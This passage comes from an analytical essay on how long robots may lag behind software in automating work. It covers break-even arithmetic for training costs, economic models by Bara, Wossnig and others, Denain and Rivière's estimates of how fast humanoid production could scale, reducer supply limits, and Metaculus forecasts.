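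Running costs also don't seem to be holding robots back. At Bara's 10²¹ operations an hour, a single robot would need about 280 H100 processors running continuously, but current policies use far less. A VLA with 7 billion parameters performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it processes. If it processes 1,000 tokens ten times a second (an assumption), it needs 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about a seventh of what one H100 can do. Better policies may be larger, but when today's robots fail at an unfamiliar chore, it is usually because they lack the skill, which more processors wouldn't fix.

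In Restrepo's terms, robots lack algorithms rather than computing power, so a model of the delay needs to include the cost of acquiring a skill.

### A break-even rule with training costs

Many economic models assume that firms automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) and *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) both use this rule. Bara's condition instead requires the world to have enough computing power to replace every worker, but a firm can profitably buy its first robot long before then.

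To include training, let *F* be the fixed cost of preparing a robot for a task, *H* the total hours that robots will spend on the task, *c* the running cost per hour and *w* the hourly wage. If the robot works as fast as a person, automation pays when

*F*/*H* + *c* < *w*

These numbers are invented to illustrate the rule. A worker costs $30 an hour. A robot costs $8 an hour to run, including wear, electricity and some supervision. Preparing the robot for the task has a fixed cost of $200,000, of which $50,000 is for the training environment and the rest is for demonstrations, computing, testing and installation. If generative models make the environment 90% cheaper, the fixed cost falls to $155,000.

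| Hours of robot work | Cost per hour before | Cost per hour after | Decision at a $30 wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | $33.00 | $27.40 | Changes from hiring a person to using a robot |
| 80,000 | $10.50 | $9.90 | Use a robot either way |

One robot working 20 hours a day would take 400 days to do 8,000 hours of work. At that volume, the cheaper environment brings the robot's hourly cost below the wage. At 80,000 hours it saves only about 56 cents an hour, and the robot would cost less than the wage even without it. A saving smaller than 90% would also be enough at 8,000 hours. With the roughly fourfold reduction estimated earlier for 100 furnished houses, the robot would cost about $28.20 an hour, still below the wage.

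Cheap environments therefore matter most for varied work, where each task occupies robots for relatively few hours. They matter less for unloading trailers, where robots can use one skill for millions of hours.

The effect is limited even for varied work. Rearranging the rule gives the number of hours at which a robot breaks even:

*H* = *F*/(*w* − *c*)

The saving lowers the threshold from about 9,100 hours to 7,000, so only tasks between those two volumes move from people to robots. The environment is a quarter of the fixed cost, so even a free one would lower the threshold by just 25%. If it were 80% of the fixed cost, making it 90% cheaper would lower the threshold to about 2,500 hours. The share of a robot's total preparation cost spent on environments therefore matters as much as how cheap they become.

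The number of tasks in that range also matters, and nobody has measured it. Suppose the number of tasks that need at least *H* hours is proportional to 1/*H*, and the largest task needs 10 million hours. Lowering the threshold from 9,100 to 7,000 hours would then make about 29% more tasks worth automating, but add only about 4% to the total hours of automated work. Cheaper environments could therefore noticeably shorten the automation delay measured in tasks, but hardly change the delay measured in paid hours.

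The robot's speed can matter more than either. Suppose the invented robot works at a third of a person's speed, the fast end of the typical range that Rivière and Denain found. It then costs $24 to run for every hour of human work it replaces, which leaves $6 to cover preparation. It needs 100,000 hours of robot work to break even, or 77,500 with the cheaper environment. At a quarter of a person's speed, the running cost alone is $32, so the robot never pays for itself, however cheap the environment is.

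### If one policy can do every task

The rule changes if a policy can learn once and then do many tasks. *H* then includes the hours spent on all of them, so the fixed cost per hour becomes tiny even for a rare chore. Binder's case for rapid robot automation depends on this possibility. He calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks, excluding running costs and any cost of training the robot for a particular task. If preparing a single robot cost another $200,000, the payback time would be about 46 weeks. If 100 robots shared that cost, it would be just over six weeks.

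Binder argues that an AI able to do all remote work would need no separate breakthrough to control a robot. Remote work includes mechanical engineering and animation, and he thinks mastering all of it requires spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. He adds that hardware is already good enough. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have used remote-controlled machines to perform surgery and build underwater structures.

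The history of remote control is good evidence that machines can do skilled work when a person controls them. It is weaker evidence that an AI could take over, because the person supplies the highly evolved motor skills that, according to Moravec's paradox, are hard to reproduce. Handling a hinge can also require reacting within a fraction of a second when it slips, which designing one does not. Robots have difficulty with unfamiliar tasks, which suggests that, for now, developers must pay much of the fixed cost again for each new task.

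If Binder is right, generated worlds could still help produce the first general robot policy, but making them cheaper after that would have little effect on the delay. Generated worlds matter more if robots must keep learning one job or one family of jobs at a time.

### Models with separate robots and AI

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models robots, which do routine work, and AI, which does cognitive work, as separate kinds of capital. Wossnig built the model to find out which taxes can reach the profits from AI, especially when the AI's owners are abroad. Robots and AI each start with half the tasks in their own field. The robots' share begins to rise in period 60 of the simulation and eventually reaches about 95%. AI's share begins to rise in period 110, grows faster and reaches about 99%.

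Robots have a head start in this model because industrial robots have been spreading for decades. The automation delay is therefore negative at levels just above one half, where robots arrive first, and infinite at levels above 95%, which robots never reach. Choosing a different level could thus change which kind of work is automated first. Wossnig chose both the starting periods and the speeds, so the model isn't evidence that they are right. It does calculate how investors divide their money between robots and AI once automation is under way.

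Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, conclude from price trends that firms will automate intelligence tasks before physical tasks. They report that the price of using AI for a given task halves roughly every six months, whereas the average inflation-adjusted price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025. That is one halving about every 13 years, and the decline is slowing. They don't calculate when physical tasks will be automated.

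Latham-Proença uses a formula for the delay between rich and poor countries that also applies to the delay between two kinds of work, and it shows how much these rates could matter. If a machine's cost has to fall by a factor of *R* and halves every *h* years, the wait is *h* × log₂ *R* years. A tenfold fall takes about 43 years if costs halve every 13 years, about 10 years if they halve every three years, and under two years if they halve every six months.

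Robot prices are a poor measure of *h*, however, because they leave out the cost of preparing the robot and any improvement in what it can do. If generated worlds made robots much more capable, the cost of the work they do could fall quickly while the price of the hardware barely changed. Latham-Proença considers such costs too hard to compare across software and robots, so he doesn't use them to set his timetable. He assumes that full automation takes 15 years in the leading economies. In his timetable, software-intensive work changes within a few years, while factories, power supplies and organisations need roughly another decade.

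The table shows where the timings in each model come from.

| Model | What is assumed | What is derived |
|---|---|---|
| Restrepo | The date when each task becomes possible to automate | The order in which firms automate tasks when computing power is scarce |
| Bara | Computing power per hour of work, and its growth | Both dates, and the delay between them |
| Wossnig | When robots and AI start to spread, and how fast | Investment in each |
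| Kording and Marinescu | Continued price trends, and the share of intelligence tasks automated | Which kind of work firms automate first, but no date for physical work |
| Latham-Proença | 15 years to full automation | The formula for the delay between countries |
| Binder | That general AI can operate robots; its arrival date is left open | How fast robots and factories could multiply afterwards |

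Only Bara derives how many years separate cognitive and physical automation, and his result follows directly from the ratio and growth rate he assumes. Binder's derivation covers the period after robots are capable, when factories and components are the limits.

### How wages could change the delay

The wage in the break-even rule will change as software automates office work. Korinek and colleagues divide workers into those in cognitive occupations and those in other occupations, such as electricians and construction workers. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Wages in cognitive occupations are then 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other occupations are 34% higher. The model stops at 2030 largely because it leaves out rapid advances in robotics.

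A 34% rise would take the $30 wage in the invented example to $40.20. The robot would then break even at about 6,200 hours even if the environment got no cheaper, compared with 7,000 hours if the environment were 90% cheaper and the wage stayed at $30. Automating office work could therefore do more than cheaper environments to make robots worthwhile. The benefit would be smaller if robots also cost more to run, for example because their maintenance technicians earned more.

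Wages for physical work could also fall. Kording and Marinescu find that as AI takes over intelligence tasks, more people compete for physical jobs. In their baseline simulation, wages rise and then fall, but if the stock of AI capital doubles every six months, wages keep rising until AI has taken over the intelligence tasks. Low wages could prolong the delay, since the hypothetical robot would need almost 11,800 hours to break even at a wage of $25 an hour.

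The models' predictions depend heavily on whether more intelligence can substitute for physical work. Kording and Marinescu assume that it mostly can't, because even better instructions have to be physically carried out. Wossnig assumes that it can to some extent. If Kording and Marinescu are right, abundant AI makes physical work the bottleneck, so whoever automates it stands to gain more. Their figure for how easily intelligence replaces physical work comes from studies of labour and machinery in manufacturing, because nobody has measured it for AI.

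Wages also differ greatly between countries. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to judge which of 18,797 tasks firms could feasibly automate in each of 124 economies. Physical machines would do about 5% of the automatable tasks in low-income countries and 25% in high-income ones. Where a worker costs $5 an hour, the hypothetical robot would be too expensive at $8 an hour to run, even if its training environment were free.

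## How fast robots could follow once they are capable

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Epoch AI researchers Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how quickly factories could produce robots in large numbers if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that human engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots.

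### Current output

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid production kept growing at its recent rate, it would reach about 75 million a year by 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust that figure, because fast growth is easy from a tiny base and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. They consider quadrupeds a better guide, since customers use them for inspection and security. Growth can be slow in a mature market such as robot arms. Deloitte reports that annual sales of industrial robots have stayed at about 500,000 since 2021.

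### What sudden demand did in the past

Denain and Rivière looked mainly at wars to estimate how fast output could grow if robots became very useful. The table shows the factor by which output grew each year, before and after demand jumped.

| Case | Before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
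| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They use a range of 1.4 to 2.2 for robots, which excludes the highest value, for rubber, and the lowest, for drones. In their example, demand jumps at the end of 2027, when they expect factories to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year, with output growing about 2.5-fold annually. The jump would raise annual growth to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. Three years of such growth would bring output to roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

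Wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks, while robot makers may get no such help. But a robot that can replace a worker would have a much larger market than any of these products, so investors might supply the money without a war. In December 2026, Rivière's *Questions by exmateriae* on the forecasting site Metaculus showed an 80% chance, from 31 forecasters, that an organisation or state will launch a $500 billion project before 2031 to expand robot manufacturing.

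### Factories and reducers

Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after construction began. Denain and Rivière expect that a robot factory built with unlimited money would take six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months. Companies would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas to make ten million humanoids a year, with 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

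For that estimate, Denain and Rivière assume that Agility Robotics' RoboFab factory will eventually make 6,000 humanoids a year. Agility built it to make 10,000 a year, but it makes between 150 and 500. The assumption is plausible because it would give RoboFab about the same output per square foot as a car factory. At 500 robots a year, however, ten million humanoids would need 12 times as much floor space as at 6,000.

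Most parts are plentiful. Precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement, are the tightest constraint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, and a fairly simple humanoid needs six of one and four of the other:

3,000,000 / 6 = 2,000,000 / 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year

This ceiling assumes that humanoid makers get every reducer, although other industries need them too. The study's ceiling of 750,000 quadrupeds a year implies that each quadruped uses four planetary reducers. The output expected by the end of 2027, 200,000 humanoids and 500,000 quadrupeds, would require 3.2 million reducers. Robot makers could need more than today's entire supply of about 3 million even before demand jumps.

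Suppliers can expand fairly easily because reducers don't require the clean rooms or nanometre precision of computer chips. Denain and Rivière expect at least twice today's output by 2028 and four times by 2030, or 10 to 30 times if demand jumps. More complex hands would use some of the additional reducers. Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators (motors and the parts that transmit their movement) in each hand, and if other makers copy this, the number of reducers per robot could triple.

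Denain and Rivière lower their estimate for the end of 2030 after allowing for factories and reducers. They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, and they think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million for 2030 (Fortune, 2026), just below the range they consider clearly achievable.

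Rivière remarks in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* that eliminating 7 million jobs would take a lot of robots. A robot that works at a third of a person's speed for 20 hours a day does about 47 hours of human work a week. At that rate, replacing 7 million people who work 40-hour weeks would take 6 million robots, or about a year of the world's robot output in the plausible range.

### How much an earlier start gains

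Suppose output reaches ten million humanoids a year at the end of 2030 and then doubles every year. If none wear out, the world will have 100 million of them by about the end of 2033 and a billion in early 2037. Even on this optimistic path, robots reach those numbers six and nine years after they become capable.

Better training environments could make robots capable sooner, but the factories would then begin their rapid expansion from a smaller base. If output grows at a continuous rate *a* before robots become capable and a faster rate *b* afterwards, making them capable Δ years sooner brings forward the date at which output reaches a given level by

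gain = Δ × (1 − *a*/*b*)

In Denain and Rivière's example, *a* is about 0.92 (the natural logarithm of 2.5) and *b* is between about 1.26 and 1.71. If robots became capable two years sooner, output would reach ten million a year only 6 to 11 months sooner.

The gain would be larger if humanoid production barely grew until robots became useful, because *a* would then be close to zero and almost the full two years would carry over. This could happen if buyers who want humanoids for research and marketing don't keep doubling their orders. Either way, manufacturers would still have to build the factories and the robots.

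### From pilot to fleet

Customers also need time to adapt. According to McKinsey, Robert Playter, speaking as chief executive of Boston Dynamics on a January 2026 panel, said that companies often need two to three years to get used to robots before they are ready to expand. He added that projections of exponential growth rarely include this delay. He expected advanced pilots with the carmaker Hyundai in 2027 and factory deployments around 2028. This is one executive's experience, and it is also a convenient excuse for slow sales, but a robot maker usually has more to gain from promising quick results.

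This delay wouldn't necessarily add two or three years to the build-up, because companies could run pilots while manufacturers build factories. A customer that received its first capable robots in 2028 might be ready for more in 2030 or 2031, when output could be in the millions. But manufacturers might not pay for enormous factories until customers have placed large orders.

Cost is another obstacle. In a survey reported by Robotics and Automation News (2025), 73.4% named high implementation cost as the greatest barrier to adoption. Metaculus forecasters expect leasing to make robots affordable for more companies by 2035. The International Federation of Robotics says that AI-driven robots are also harder to test and validate, and that companies need safety certification and clear rules on liability.

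Fleets can also outgrow the people who support them. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that left traffic lights dark. Waymo's driverless taxis got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm what to do. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Brooks, a roboticist, thinks getting a technology to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

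His example of exceptionally fast growth is SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose total launches grew by 38% a year for eight years. To match Denain and Rivière's wartime comparisons, humanoid output would have to grow by 250% to 450% a year. Rockets are a poor model for mass production, but the difference shows how unusual such growth would be for a complex machine.

State of AI, an investor-run report, lists the evidence that would show humanoids moving beyond pilots: whether customers renew their contracts, how much they use the robots, how often people have to intervene, and how much maintenance and integration cost.

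### Whether physical obstacles will take decades

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, and Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR disagree by decades about when AI could sustain itself without people. Their milestone in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a population of AI systems that could keep growing even if every human died, which would require automated mines, power plants and chip factories. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

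He bases his view partly on Starship's delivery robots. When he saw them six years earlier, they worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human support and low profit margins slowed their spread. A robot that replaces a well-paid worker could earn much more than one that delivers lunch, so robots that do more valuable work may spread faster than Starship's did.

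The number of robots in use depends on how long they last as well as how fast they are made. If factories make *P* robots a year and each lasts *L* years, the fleet can't grow beyond *P* × *L*. At ten million robots a year, the fleet levels off at 20 million if each robot lasts two years and at 100 million if each lasts ten. A fleet of robots whose elbow motors failed every week would also need an enormous repair workforce.

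Cotra thinks robots' brains limit them more than their bodies do. She expects AI to become much more intelligent and expects companies to automate physical and software work in parallel. Timothy Lee answers that a simple machine can often do 90% of a task if a person brings it the parts, so people and robots will work together for a long time.

Much of the disagreement is about the last few percent of the work. Timothy Lee expects machines to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest, so his 50-year estimate is not the time until robots do half of all physical work. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to a fleet of 100 million to a billion robots, compared with six to nine years in the optimistic calculation above.

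Brooks predicts that robots in real use will remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036. If he is right, the sudden leap that Denain and Rivière imagine won't extend to every manual job by then. But they point out that warehousing, logistics and light manufacturing don't require full dexterity.

### If robots could learn from very little data

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues, by contrast, that AI will automate AI research and then rapidly improve its own software. During this "software intelligence explosion", AI would design a way of learning that needs no more examples than a person does. Developers could then collect the data for most jobs within months. For each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head cameras, supplying about 300 years of experience in four months.

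A method developed inside a data centre might fail in the physical world, but Forethought argues that learning algorithms transfer well to new fields, even though trained models transfer badly. The AlphaZero algorithm can learn both chess and Go, for example, although a model trained to play chess can't play Go. The transformer, a model design first developed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control.

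AlphaZero and transformers show that a learning method can work in many fields, but both needed huge amounts of practice or data, so they don't show that a method can learn physical skills from only a few examples. Head cameras also don't record how hard a hand grips, and apprentices learn partly by practising.

If Forethought is right, the cost of training environments is a temporary problem, because a robot that can learn a chore in one kitchen doesn't need thousands of generated ones. Generated environments might still help AI become that efficient at learning. Forethought's list of ways to learn from less real-world data includes synthetic data and, more speculatively, detailed simulations of real work.

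Forethought guesses that AI will learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. Factories would still have to make the robots needed for physical work. Binder argues that an AI able to do all remote work could also operate robots. On either view, robots would become capable soon after software does, and most of the delay in automating physical work would come from manufacturing and adoption.

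### What forecasters expect

Forecasters on Metaculus expect several robot milestones in the early 2030s:

- In June 2026, Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* gave August 2030, from 19 forecasters.
- In November 2025, Metaculus gave April 2032 for a reliable, general household robot, with a range of 2029 to 2037, from 53 forecasters.
- In December 2026, Metaculus gave August 2032 for robots that can build a small house on their own, from 16 forecasters.

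Such small groups can produce forecasts that don't fit together. In October 2025, Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) gave a forecast of 3.47 million sold for household tasks alone before 2031. If shipments grow steadily from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, as Bank of America's figures imply, they total only about 2.4 million for all uses over those five years.

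Subtracting a software forecast from a robot forecast doesn't give a reliable delay either. In July 2026, Metaculus forecast the first general AI system for November 2030, about 17 months before its date for the household robot. But Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms leading professionals at non-physical work. Subtracting that date from the household-robot date would give a delay of minus 18 years. The forecasters and definitions differ, so neither result means much.

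Surveys that ask the same people about software and robots avoid comparing different groups of forecasters, but they don't estimate the delay between software and robot automation. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and other groups about three scenarios for 2030. In the "moderate" scenario, AI can do almost all five-day freelance programming jobs and robots wash dishes as fast as people. In the "rapid" scenario, robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave these two scenarios a combined probability of 61.4%.

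The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, not how widely it is used. Even in the rapid scenario, economists expect 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62% now, so they evidently expect capable machines to change employment slowly.

None of these forecasters names simulation or world models as the reason for an earlier date. The closest is a Metaculus question about whether a general-purpose robot that learns new tasks from video will sell for under $20,000 before 2030. The probability rose from 50% in November 2025 to 74% in July 2026, when Metaculus listed progress in video and autonomous learning as the top reason. That progress could include practice in video models, but it could also mean learning from recordings of people. Other listed reasons include Chinese government support and falling prices. The consultancy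 Forrester says better transfer from simulation has helped bring humanoids closer to business use, but it gives no date.

### Why both dates may move

AI agents already speed up robotics by generating objects, reward functions and whole simulations, but they can't shorten every step. Ambi Robotics' agents took about ten hours to develop fixes that then needed ten days of testing on working robots. Agents ten times faster would have cut the total from about 250 hours to 241, or by less than 4%.

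Agents also make software environments cheaper to build. Forethought expects AI systems to write tests and build practice environments for the parts of AI research they do badly. An AI company can see where its agents fail in its own research, train them on practice tasks based on those failures, and try the improved agents on the same work. A robot developer has to run part of that cycle on physical machines.

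A hypothetical example shows how such gains could change the delay between software and robot automation. Without cheaper environments, software would automate half of knowledge work in 2030, and robots would automate half of physical work in 2040.

| Effect of cheaper environments | Software date | Robot date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2030 | 2040 | 10 years |
| Only robots benefit, by two years | 2030 | 2038 | 8 years |
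| Both benefit by two years | 2028 | 2038 | 10 years |
| Both become capable two years sooner, but manufacturing halves the gain for robots | 2028 | 2039 | 11 years |

In the last row, robots arrive sooner than they otherwise would, but the delay still gets longer. Halving the gain is close to the more favourable result from Denain and Rivière's growth rates, where robots that became capable two years sooner reached large numbers about 11 months sooner.

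More capable software could also speed up manufacturing. AI could help design reducers that are easier to make, plan factories or manage suppliers, none of which Denain and Rivière include. If it raised the growth of humanoid output from 3.5-fold to 5.5-fold a year, production would rise from 200,000 robots a year to ten million in about 2.3 years instead of 3.1. Robots that assemble other robots could shorten this further, but Denain and Rivière expect that to matter only after manufacturers have put many capable robots to work.
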